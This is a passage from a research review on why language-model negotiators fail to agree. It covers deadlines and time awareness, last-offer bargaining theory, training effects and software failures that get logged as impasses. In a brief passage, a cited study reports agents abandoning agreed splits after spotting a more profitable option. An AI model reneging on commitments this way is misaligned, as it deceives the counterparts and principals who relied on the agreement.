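| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 | 1,498 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 | 1,792 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9 | 208 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 | 615 |
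| Claude Sonnet 4.5, very high reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 | 785 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 | 2,555 |

The countdown helped in most configurations, but only five of the ten differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Some models had almost no chance to bargain. GPT-5's messages took about 140 seconds to speak in an average negotiation, less than half of the average limit, and its reasoning used up much of the rest. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B managed about two turns, enough for one offer and one reply, so its impasse rate of 97% or more is almost no evidence of how willing it is to concede. Sehgal and colleagues also don't treat either case as a clean test of time awareness.

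Long messages could have the same effect as long reasoning. GPT-5.1 reasoned very little, but its average message took 86 seconds to speak, so fewer than three fitted into 240 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was similar. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that poor negotiating skill caused Claude's near-zero agreement rates. But they ran the turn-limit test only on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so wordiness seems at least as plausible a cause.

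The time limit changed which model looked more rigid. When agents learned the limit only once, the impasse rate at 240 seconds was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 76% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. At 360 seconds, it was 21% for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Qwen.

Newer models still spend too long reasoning in other tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on games and web tasks that keep changing while the model thinks. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when the software paused the clock during its reasoning, but 14% when the clock kept running. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the clock was paused, but it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8% when the clock kept running. In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning included the 10-second limit for its move, but the model then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates.

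### A harder negotiation and the missing human comparison

Sehgal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second case, in which a start-up hires an animator and the two sides negotiate eight issues. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached no deals at 240 or 300 seconds, with or without the countdown. At 360, 420 and 480 seconds, it reached 3, 5 and 4 deals per 100 with the countdown, and none without it.

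If the countdown had no effect, all 12 deals would fall in the same group only about once in 2,000 tries, so the direction of the effect is probably real. But because at least 95% of pairs in each group reached an impasse, the results show little about the effect's usual size. They also don't show how many of these pairs failed for lack of time and how many couldn't have agreed anyway.

Nobody has yet tested people on the hiring task under the same rules, so it is unclear whether a 96% impasse rate is unusually high. Many pairs in the department-head experiment, which used people, settled in the last five seconds, but they were dividing a single budget and typing at their own pace.

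*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) does compare models with people, though on a different task. Pairs of players cooperated to defuse a bomb in a video game with a live countdown. One player could see the bomb and the other had the instructions. Nine of ten human pairs defused an entry-level bomb, but none of the models did. The models also struggled when they had a single puzzle and unlimited time to think, so the clock cannot be the only reason for the gap.

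### What models can infer about elapsed time

Some research suggests that models can link text to time when a question calls for it. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), models judged which of two responses had taken longer to generate, given that both came from the same model at a constant speed. They were right 67% to 92% of the time without further clues, and 93% to 100% when they saw each response's token count. Models also gave shorter answers to users who said they were in a hurry, which fits the success of the urgency note.

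Models are much worse at estimating their own speed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model cannot observe how fast it generates text, which depends on the hardware and the network. Before starting short tasks, GPT-5 typically estimated that they would take about six times as long as they did. After finishing, it estimated an average of 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19.

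These errors don't easily explain the impasses in the hiring task, because an agent that overestimates how long its messages take should think the deadline is closer than it is and settle early. It seems more likely that the agents rarely made an estimate or did not act on it.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, found a similar failure to use available information. They tested whether models would look up a fact again once enough time had passed for it to change, and compared their choices with human judgements. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models scored above 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The Qwen3 models quoted a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect.

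Models also looked up facts more often in longer conversations, so they may use the number of turns as a rough measure of time. That would help explain why GPT-5.1-chat-latest handled turn limits so much better than limits in seconds.

### Models released later in 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated the hiring task with the models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *AgentTime*, in which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on coding, research and other tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%.

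This is a large improvement for at least one model, but it depends on access to the time. The researchers also asked agents how long a finished task had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error was 7% when its record of the session included timestamps and other clues. Without them, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and the other two models' estimates by a factor of about 2.6. The errors were smaller when the researchers left out a set of short science questions.

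Working for a full hour when asked to is a different skill from settling before a deadline, so these results cannot predict impasse rates. But they suggest that current models would still negotiate differently if they could see a clock, and that some would manage their time much better than others.

Newer models also trade differently under deadlines, though not always better. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some agents were told to complete at least three sales within five simulated days and two purchases within three. These agents made 1,921 deals, compared with 1,457 under ordinary instructions, but their attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, so some of the extra agreements were promises the sellers could not keep. The agents received the deadlines and the targets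 together, so either could have caused the change.

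## Known endings, random endings and the cost of delay

An agent that knows how much time is left may still refuse good offers because it expects to make the last offer itself. That advantage depends on how the episode ends. An experimenter can announce the final round, keep it secret, let a random draw stop the talks after any failed round, or shrink the payoff with every round of delay. This choice can give two tasks very different impasse rates even if they allow the same number of rounds on average.

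### Who makes the last offer

Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 points over two periods, where a period is one offer and the reply to it. Ann makes the first offer. If Ben rejects it, the total shrinks to 60 points and he makes the second offer. If Ann rejects that one, both get nothing.

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, working back from the last period. Period 2 is an ultimatum, so in theory Ben can keep almost all 60 points. He therefore rejects any offer below 60 in period 1. Ann does best to offer him 60 and keep 40, and they agree at once.

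With a third period added, the pie is down to 36 points by the end, and Ann makes the last offer. She could keep all 36, so in period 2 Ben has to give her 36 of the 60 points, which leaves him 24. In period 1, Ann therefore needs to offer him only 24 and keeps 76, nearly double her share with two periods.

If the pie keeps a fraction *δ* of its value from each period to the next and there are *T* periods, the first proposer's share is

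(1 − (−*δ*)^*T*) / (1 + *δ*)

The table gives this share in points out of 100.

| Value kept each period | 2 periods | 3 periods | 10 periods | 11 periods | No last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 76 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 91 | 34.3 | 69.1 | 52.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |

A last offer ten periods away hardly matters when delay sharply reduces the value of a deal, but if delay doesn't affect that value, whoever makes the last offer gets everything, however far away it is. Many AI tasks have a fixed cap on offers and no penalty for delay, so in theory raising the cap from 10 offers to 11 shifts the advantage to the other side.

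The theory predicts immediate agreement in every case, but only if both sides work out the same solution. If only one side does, it may reject every offer until it can make the final one, which the other side may then refuse as unfair. An observer would see one party as rigid, but if the cap allowed one more offer, the other party might look rigid instead.

The way the software counts turns also affects who makes the last usable offer. If accepting an offer takes up a turn, nobody can accept an offer made in the final turn, so in a ten-turn game the last usable offer comes in turn nine, from the player who moved first. If the game instead has ten periods, each with an offer and a reply, the player who moved second makes the last usable offer in period ten.

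### How people respond to the last offer

People seem to make little use of this advantage. In *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, Heggedal and McKay (2024) repeated an experiment by Ochs and Roth with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, running 250 games of each version. In two of the versions, points kept 60% of their value per period for the first proposer and 40% for the responder. Theory predicts a first offer of 40% of the pie with two periods and 16% with three. First offers averaged 42.3% and 43.4%, and responders rejected 12% and 13% of them.

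The type of delay cost mattered more. In versions where the points kept their value but each rejection postponed the players' payment by a week or a month, responders rejected 28% to 36% of first offers, compared with 12% to 23% when the pie shrank. When the next period took place a week later, they rejected 29% to 36%.

Heggedal and McKay suggest that players were less sure how patient their opponents were. Players probably also lost less by waiting. In a separate task, participants' choices implied that they valued money about 13% less if it came a week later and 16% less if it came a month later, far below the 40% or 60% lost when the pie shrank. The rejection rates count refusals of a first offer, and many of the pairs could still agree afterwards, so they are not impasse rates. But they show that how often people refuse depends on how the experimenter penalizes delay.

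### Random stopping

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the software ends the talks after each failed round. A player who could get 50 points in the next round then expects 45, the same as if the pie shrank by 10%. For a player who is indifferent to risk and gets nothing from an impasse, the random ending and the shrinking pie therefore create the same incentive to settle.

But the equivalence depends on the player's attitude to risk and disagreement payoff. A player who dislikes risk will give up more points to avoid the draw. If the player values points by their square root, a 90% chance of 50 points is worth only as much as a certain 40.5, so the 10% stopping chance works like a 19% loss. A good disagreement payoff makes the stopping chance matter less. A player who would get 40 points if the talks ended without a deal expects 49 from waiting, so the same stopping chance lowers the expected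 payoff by only one point instead of five.

The rules also differ in how many impasses they cause, even when the average payoff is the same. Suppose a pair needs six rounds to agree. If the talks have a 10% chance of ending after each round, the pair reaches the sixth round 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and ends in an impasse the other 41%. If the pie instead shrinks by 10% a round, the pair always agrees and splits a pie worth 59 points.

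The next table applies three rules to the six pairs from the linear model, which need between 5 and 30 rounds. A 10% chance of stopping after each round allows ten rounds on average, so it is comparable with a fixed cap of ten.

| Rounds the pair needs | 10% stopping chance | Cap of 10 rounds | Pie shrinks 10% a round, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
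| 10 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 77% | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All six pairs | 60% | 33% | 0% |

Random stopping nearly doubles the overall impasse rate compared with the cap, even though the pairs behave identically. Real negotiators might concede faster when any round could be the last, which would narrow the difference.

In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) gave each negotiation a 25% chance of ending after every disagreement, and all participants knew this. Each disagreement also postponed a player's payment by a week or a month. The more patient side gained an advantage worth less than 3.5% of the total, and around half of the opening proposals were equal splits. Close to 75% of pairs agreed immediately. The software would have stopped a quarter of the rest, so about 6% of all negotiations must have ended in an impasse after a single rejected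 offer, which is very little evidence of rigidity.

Kim and colleagues point out that random stopping is also limited because it imposes the same risk on both parties. An experimenter who wants delay to cost one side more has to use a shrinking pie or postponed payments.

A smaller amount of randomness might remove the last offer without stopping many pairs early. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2025) registered a 384-participant experiment to study this in *Bargaining and Deadlines*. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and the deadline comes either at exactly 90 seconds or at a random moment up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds later. The design also varies whether the parties know each other's valuations and whether payoffs shrink slightly over time.

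The impasse rate is one of the main outcomes. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, about 25% of feasible negotiations failed, and they expect to detect a change of roughly 8 percentage points. The registry entry dates from December 2025, just before the planned start, and contains no results. A difference in the trial would show that a few seconds of uncertainty can change the impasse rate with almost no change in the time available.

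### Known and open-ended limits for language models

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, varied the horizon in more than 80,000 games between 13 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, two models divided a sum of money that usually lost value with each round. They had either 12 rounds, which the prompt announced, or a large number that they were not told. In another, a seller and a buyer negotiated a price over 1 round, 10 rounds or an open-ended number. (A round here is one offer and the reply.)

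When the models divided money, open-ended games were 3.0 to 3.7 percentage points more efficient than 12-round games. Efficiency is the share of the original sum that the players received after any loss from delay, with an impasse counting as zero. The higher efficiency could therefore come from fewer impasses or faster deals.

In the price negotiations, delay cost nothing. A game counted as efficient if the players made a profitable sale at a price acceptable to both, or made no sale when the seller valued the product more than the buyer did. The table shows the difference in efficiency, in percentage points, from a one-round game with private valuations and no written messages.

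| Valuations | Written messages | 1 round | 10 rounds | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to both | No | 6.8 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
| Known to both | Yes | 5.5 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| Private | No | 0 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Private | Yes | −2.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that longer interaction consistently improved efficiency, but the last two rows contradict this. When valuations were private, efficiency was about 4 points higher with a known limit of 10 rounds than in an open-ended game, with a margin of error of 1.7 points on each figure. This may be because an announced last round pushes models to settle, which matters more when neither side knows how much room there is for a deal.

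The models averaged fewer than three decisions per game in both tasks, so most games ended long before a limit of 10 or 12 rounds. The known limit must have worked mainly by changing what the models expected. Removing the cost of delay had a similarly modest effect in the supply-contract experiment described earlier.

GLEE is limited evidence on impasses because its efficiency scores also count bad deals and losses from delay. It also cannot isolate the advantage of making the last offer, because the second player makes that offer in the 12-round game and there is no version with 11 or 13 rounds for comparison.

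### Agents that learn the length of an episode

An agent can learn about a time limit from its training as well as from its prompt. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeats a task many times and shifts towards behaviour that earned a higher reward. If every episode has the same length, the agent can learn a strategy that works only at that length.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, where small neural networks divided peppers, cherries and strawberries. With a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until turn nine and then make a lopsided ultimatum. To prevent this, the researchers drew each game's limit at random from 4 to 10 turns, averaging about 7.

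This hides the last turn, but the risk that the game ends still rises over time. Under the distribution they used, the chance that the game stops is roughly 10% after turn four and more than half after turn nine, so agents have increasing reason to settle.

The random limit also reversed one of the study's comparisons. Agents that shared their rewards and could see each other's proposals got 93% of the best possible joint reward, slightly less than the 95% they got with no communication. When they always had ten turns, they did better with proposals. A researcher who tested only one of these limits would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether proposals help.

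*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a simple example. An agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump and earn 1 point. After jumping, it is trapped and loses a point at every later step. The best strategy is to jump at the last step. An agent that can see the remaining time learns this, while one that cannot does best never to jump. In a more realistic task, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, because it would not have to get up again.

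A negotiator could learn to make its only real concession in the final round. It would then look completely rigid in a test that ended earlier without warning.

Pardo and colleagues recommend showing the agent how much time remains if the limit is part of the real task. If the limit exists only to make training practical, they recommend that the training software add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing, rather than treat running out of time as a true ending. With this correction, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In bargaining, the same correction would credit two agents who were 2 points apart at the cap with the deal they were about to make.

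Recent work on language models also uses fixed limits. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer in episodes of at most six rounds, with the buyer speaking first in each. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller bargains with several buyers under a single limit on its total turns. Every message to one buyer leaves fewer turns for the others, so a buyer may get no deal only because the seller used its turns on the others.

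Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained seller models of four sizes under a cap of 12 rounds, or 24 turns. The seller always opened, so it also made the last offer that the buyer could accept. The prompts did not include the cap, but the rewards strongly favoured agreement before it. A deal earned the seller between 0 and 1, depending on the terms, and no deal earned −0.3. A further penalty began at the end of round 9 and grew to 0.05 by round 12. The worst possible deal in the last round was therefore worth −0.05, and an impasse at the cap −0.35. A seller that fully learned these incentives would accept any terms rather than reach the cap, and its low impasse rate would mostly reflect the penalty.

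The remedy for artificial time limits cannot be applied directly here, because the training method does not estimate future rewards. Tabacof and Joglekar also used the same cap for training and testing, so their results cannot show how the sellers would perform under a different one. Most of the sellers show little sign of having learned to wait for the end. Before training, 3.7% to 20% of deals came at turn 16 or later, when the test prompts began telling both sides to converge. Training changed that share by between −7.5 and +5 percentage points in all versions but one.

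The exception was the smallest model, which was trained with a learning rate ten times the usual one. Its share of late deals rose by 13 percentage points, and in the negotiations that failed it kept making counter-offers without conceding. This behavior is closer to real rigidity than most impasses at a cap, and it appeared even though the reward penalized failure.

Different stages of training can also move the impasse rate in opposite directions under the same round limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Qwen3-14B sold to GPT-4.1 with a ten-round limit. Before training, its impasse rate in feasible episodes was 2.7%. The rate rose to 50.7% after Qwen3-14B learned to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then fell to 1.0% after reinforcement learning.

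The imitation stage made the model more selective and generally helped it capture more of the surplus when it agreed to a deal. Reinforcement learning undid both changes. The outcome-based part of the reward was zero both for walking away, even when no good deal existed, and for accepting a loss, so the model had nothing to gain from refusing. The smaller Qwen3-8B went further in this direction. As a seller facing o3-mini, it made loss-making deals in 6.5% of infeasible episodes, up from 4.0% before any training.

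## When software failures are recorded as failures to agree

Suppose the seller of the bicycle asks $215 and the buyer is willing to accept. If both are language models, several steps have to work before the test software records a deal. The software must send the instructions and earlier messages to the buyer's model, receive a reply, extract an action and a price from it, check them against the rules, and determine whether the two sides have agreed. If any step fails, the software may end the episode without a deal and record an impasse, even though both parties were willing to trade at $215.

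Even rare failures add up over a long episode. If each turn has a 1% chance of a fatal error, such errors will end about 10% of 10-turn episodes, 18% of 20-turn episodes and 45% of 60-turn episodes. Raising the round cap therefore gives slow negotiators more time to agree but also makes a software failure more likely.

### A transcript that keeps growing

A language model usually keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the software resends the conversation each time. That text, and normally the reply as well, has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once.

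Suppose the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each message takes up 300. The model then reads 7,700 tokens before it writes the 20th message and 19,700 before it writes the 60th. An 8,000-token window has no room for a 21st message, so the software must stop, drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. If it drops the message containing the $215 offer, the buyer may not know there is an offer to accept.

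Many current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a simple price negotiation should rarely fill the context window. Overflow is more likely with small models, long documents or many parties. Researchers may also shorten the history to save money. In the same example, tripling the number of messages from 20 to 60 increases the total input the models read almost sevenfold, from 97,000 tokens to 651,000.

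In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When they cut the message history in a rental negotiation, the talks quickly went off course, and the models could not recover from the gaps. They therefore kept the full history in their main experiments but give no agreement rates for the shortened versions. But agents also wrote private notes at every turn, and they agreed most often when they wrote each new note without seeing the earlier ones.

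The five agents in Andric's regulation talks saw only the last five turns, which may have contributed to their near-total failure to agree. But the same limit applied in every condition, including the one in which agents kept notes and mostly agreed. Giving agents the same kind of notes ready-made had no effect, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation, and writing the notes seems to have mattered more than having them.

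In other games, a longer history can reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models were shown in repeated games. Some models cooperated most when shown five rounds or fewer, and less as the history grew. With 80 rounds of history, Gemma-3-12B inferred that its partner was persistently uncooperative.

No study seems to have measured how the impasse rate in a bargaining task changes with context length. Impasses could plausibly occur because earlier offers drop out of the context, but the size of this effect is unknown.

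### Agreements that agents forget

Models can lose track of an agreement even in a short conversation. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents had to share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. They exchanged up to five messages each, then separately submitted the amounts they wanted. If their requests exceeded the supply, neither earned anything.

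This happened in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. A language model acting as judge labeled 41.7% of these failed rounds as containing an abandoned agreement, compared with roughly one in eight of the others. Sometimes an agent proposed a split and then worked out a new allocation without referring to its own proposal. Other times, an agent broke the agreement after noticing a more profitable option. The judge's label covers both cases, though only the second looks deliberate. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

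A round has at most ten messages, so a full context window is an unlikely cause. Yao and colleagues also tested erasing one agent's history between rounds. Rounds with the best joint result became less common for Qwen 3.5 Flash (down 7.7 percentage points) and GPT-5 mini (down 6.3), but slightly more common for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Exceeding the supply is not an impasse. But if a negotiation task required both parties to enter the agreed terms separately, a similar lapse would give the software two different contracts, and it would record no deal.

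### Replies that are cut short or never arrive

Researchers often limit the number of tokens in each reply. If the model reaches the limit before it states its offer, the software receives an incomplete message. Long reasoning can use up this token budget, just as it used up the time in the hiring task. Andric allowed 384 tokens per turn in the basic condition and 1,024 when agents kept notes. Tests with matched budgets ruled out the larger budget as the reason the note-takers agreed more often.

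A reply can also arrive too late. In the freight tournament run by de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, the software made up to three attempts to get a usable reply before an agent forfeited the negotiation. Calls to deepseek-r1:70b took about 92 seconds on average, and the model kept hitting the 90-second timeout. On three successive days in the log, all three attempts at its first decision failed. Eight of the nine calls timed out and the other ended in a server error, so the agent forfeited each time without making an offer.

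The researchers attribute the timeouts to their workstation, whose graphics processor could not hold the whole model. A faster machine or a longer timeout might have produced a very different result. The forfeits also affected the comparison of profits, because a carrier that made no deal earned zero. One of the rule-based carriers lost about $61 on average, so deepseek-r1:70b significantly outperformed it while almost never trading.

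Retries work better when errors are brief and unrelated. If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row is one in a million. Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, recorded the cause of every retry in a set of procurement negotiations. In one run, 53 of 5,340 turns (1%) needed a retry, mostly because a provider was limiting the number of requests. Those turns were spread over 29 of 405 dialogues (7%), and software without retries might have recorded all 29 as impasses. Fifty of the 53 retries involved the same Alibaba model, so the errors could also have made that model look more rigid than the others.

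Software that carries on after a failed call can create a different problem by making a broken connection look like a refusal to concede. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of groups of models exchanging estimates, reused a model's previous estimate when its requests kept failing. In bargaining, the equivalent rule would repeat the agent's last offer. The study reduces this risk by reporting failures separately, including 23 of 135 original trials in one task that produced no usable observations.

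Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench avoids the problem on the counterpart's side, where the language model supplies only the wording. If that model fails, the software substitutes a standard sentence, and the price or decision stays the same.

### Acceptances in the wrong format

Another negotiation in the freight tournament ended because a model wrote its acceptance in the wrong format. The rules required the amount field to be empty unless the agent was making an offer. The smaller deepseek-r1:7b replied with "accept" and an amount of $3,022.19. The software rejected the reply and asked again. The model gave the same answer twice more and forfeited the negotiation.

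A human reader would probably take this as agreement to a price of $3,022.19. But the log contains only the language model's own actions, so a reader can't tell whether the other side had offered that price. Formatting may also not have been the only problem, because earlier the same day the model sent a correctly formatted acceptance when there was no offer it was allowed to accept.

The tournament's main measure, match rate, did not reflect this failure. Each agent bargained with several counterparts at once, and deepseek-r1:7b found a trading partner every day in that role, so its match rate was 100% even though a formatting fault had ended at least one of its negotiations.

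Formatting errors can also distort the record of a negotiation without ending it. Andric's software treated a reply it could not parse as opposition to the proposal, so it would have recorded a misformatted concession as a refusal.

### Deals that the software misses

When agents negotiate in ordinary language, the software has to detect whether they reached an agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, checked this step in 30 free-text negotiations. Their software had recorded three as failures to agree. Two were clear agreements that it had missed, and the third was ambiguous.

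Correcting the two errors reduced the impasse rate from 10% to about 3% and weakened the case for a stricter format. Agents using structured messages reached agreement every time, but most of their apparent 10-point advantage over free text came from the detector.

Davidson and colleagues handled the same problem by reporting two agreement rates. Agents had to declare a deal with the phrase "We agree on all issues", and they also listed acceptable terms in their private notes. The researchers counted a soft agreement when the two agents' notes matched, and a hard agreement when both agents had also used the phrase. The table shows their average results for models negotiating with copies of themselves, converted to impasse rates.

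| Model | Impasse rate, soft agreements count | Impasse rate, only hard agreements count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 39% | 74% |
| Command-light | 51% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 60% |
| Command | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 81% |
| Chat-bison | 81% | 90% |

Claude 2 has the lowest impasse rate under the first definition, but GPT-3.5 does under the second. Claude 2 probably lost many agreements because it followed instructions poorly. It kept to the word limits in fewer than 10% of its notes and messages.

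The phrase requirement can miss a real agreement, but matching private notes don't prove that the agents told each other what they would accept. Davidson and colleagues considered extracting the terms from the public messages, but found this too unreliable with the tools they had.

More recent software can read written agreements well. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), a translation model turned each written contract into a fixed set of prices, quantities and payments, and the software flagged any missing term. All 1,403 proposals had complete terms after translation, including the 159 that agents accepted. Four of the accepted contracts contained arithmetic inconsistencies, which the researchers left uncorrected in the results.

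### Declared impasses and cap hits

Even when the software works, "no deal" combines different endings. Lee kept agreements, declared impasses and cap hits separate in a task where two agents negotiated five terms of a procurement contract. The study asked whether agents could save money by writing in a shorter notation. Some pairs used English throughout, some first had to agree on a notation, and some received one ready-made. These are the results for GPT-5.4 nano negotiating with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

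| Condition | Dialogues | Agreement | Declared impasse | Cap reached | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 1 | 65 | 52 | 17.6 |
| Agents choose a notation | 135 | 9 | 106 | 20 | 10.8 |
| Notation supplied | 112 | 0 | 92 | 20 | 12.3 |

The overall impasse rates are similar, at 99%, 93% and 100%. But 44% of the English dialogues reached the turn cap, compared with 15% of those in which agents chose a notation. More turns might have helped some of the 52 English pairs that ran out of turns, but most pairs that chose their own notation stopped before the cap. The agents could agree on other things, since they settled on a notation in 121 of the 135 dialogues.

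Lee counted a declared impasse as correct in the 45 of 135 dialogues that were infeasible. Of the 106 declared impasses, 36 came from these dialogues and 70 from the 90 feasible ones. Altogether, 38 dialogues ended correctly, which implies that only 2 of the 9 agreements were acceptable to both sides. An agreement rate would have counted the other 7 as successes.

Formatting errors probably don't explain the impasses among pairs that were given a notation, because both agents followed it more than 99% of the time. Such errors are harder to rule out among pairs that invented their own notation, since Lee had no tool for checking whether they followed it. The prompts also reminded agents at every turn how to accept or declare an impasse and how many turns remained. Without this reminder, agents writing in English forgot the required words. The reminder may have prevented missed agreements,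 but it might also have encouraged agents to give up, which Lee did not test.

Negotiations that reach the turn limit also need more detailed records, because the two sides may be close to agreement at that point. In trials by Davidson and colleagues, copies of GPT-4 often came within about $100 of each other on rent and then kept moving towards the middle in small steps. Showing them which round they were in raised their agreement rate by almost 50%.

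### A classification of endings

Before it calculates an impasse rate, a study should record how each episode ended and, separately, whether a deal was feasible. It should save every raw reply, including those the software rejected. It should also log both sides' offers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a faulty acceptance matched a real offer.

Episodes that never finished need a label separate from failures to agree. Lee's main run reached its spending limit after 1,053 of 1,215 dialogues, but the software had shuffled the order, so the missing dialogues were spread fairly evenly across models and conditions. An earlier run had worked through one pair of models at a time and stopped before reaching three of the six pairs. Andric reran a batch of GPT-5.2 negotiations after a provider outage made the first results unusable.

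The following classification keeps these cases apart:

| Ending | What to save | What it says about rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement acceptable to both sides | Terms and round | No impasse to explain |
| Agreement worse than no deal for one side | Terms and reservation values | A bargaining mistake, not evidence of healthy flexibility |
| One side rejects or walks away | Who ended the talks and both last offers | Possible evidence if a deal was feasible |
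| Round cap or deadline | Both last offers and recent concessions | Unclear, because the parties might still have agreed |
| Invalid action after all retries | Every raw reply and the rule it broke | Unclear until someone reads the replies |
| Input or reply cut short | Token counts, limits and missing text | None from the cut itself |
| Timeout, request limit or server error | Cause, number of attempts and waiting time | None |
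| Agreement missed by the detector | Transcript and corrected outcome | None, because the parties agreed |
| Episode not started or abandoned by the researchers | Reason and last completed turn | None from the missing outcome |

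## Estimating rigidity from negotiations that were cut short

When a round cap stops a negotiation, the record shows only that the parties had not agreed by then. Statisticians call such an episode censored, because observation ended before anyone could see whether the parties would agree. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial closes before some patients have relapsed, and labour economists have it when their data end before some strikes do. Both groups analyse how long each case lasted, as well as whether the relapse or settlement occurred. The same methods can help distinguish negotiators who agree slowly from those who would never agree.

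### Slow or immovable

The agreement hazard is the probability that a pair agrees in a given round, given that it has not already agreed. If 15 of 100 pairs agree in round 1, that round's hazard is 15%. If 17 of the remaining 85 agree in round 2, that round's hazard is 20%.

A pair reaches the cap only by failing to agree in every round before it. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard in round *t* and the cap is the only way to fail, the impasse rate at a cap of *T* rounds is

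(1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*T*))

Suppose two negotiators, A and B, each bargain many times with the same counterpart, and a deal is always feasible. A agrees with probability 0.15 in each round. B never agrees in 20% of episodes and agrees with probability 0.4 in each round of the others. After *T* rounds, A's impasse rate is 0.85^*T*, and B's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6^*T*.

| Round cap | Impasse rate, A | Impasse rate, B |
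|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 26% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 4% | 20% |

A looks much more rigid with a cap of 5, but B does with a cap of 20, because A is slow, while B is usually quick but sometimes immovable.

"Rigidity" fits B's immovable episodes best, because no amount of time would produce a deal, even though both sides should want one. We can't tell from the hazard alone whether A is conceding in very small steps, which would be a mild form of rigidity, or writing long messages or searching for better terms.

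*When LLM Agents Negotiate* shows a similar contrast. The flagship models took longer than the baseline models but always agreed, while 23 of the baseline pairs still had no deal at the cap. Those pairs may have been immovable or just a few rounds away from agreeing.

A hazard describes a pair of negotiators, so it is hard to assign rigidity to one side. Geraghty and Wiseman (2007), in *Wage Strikes in 1880s America*, faced this problem with 1,108 strikes. They modeled each strike as a war of attrition, in which each side has a maximum time it will hold out and the strike ends when one side gives up. The strike's length equals the loser's limit but is only a lower bound on the winner's. To learn about each side separately, they used conditions that affected only one side's costs, such as the wages strikers could earn elsewhere. In an AI experiment, a researcher can instead give every negotiator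 the same counterpart.

### Hazards for many negotiators at once

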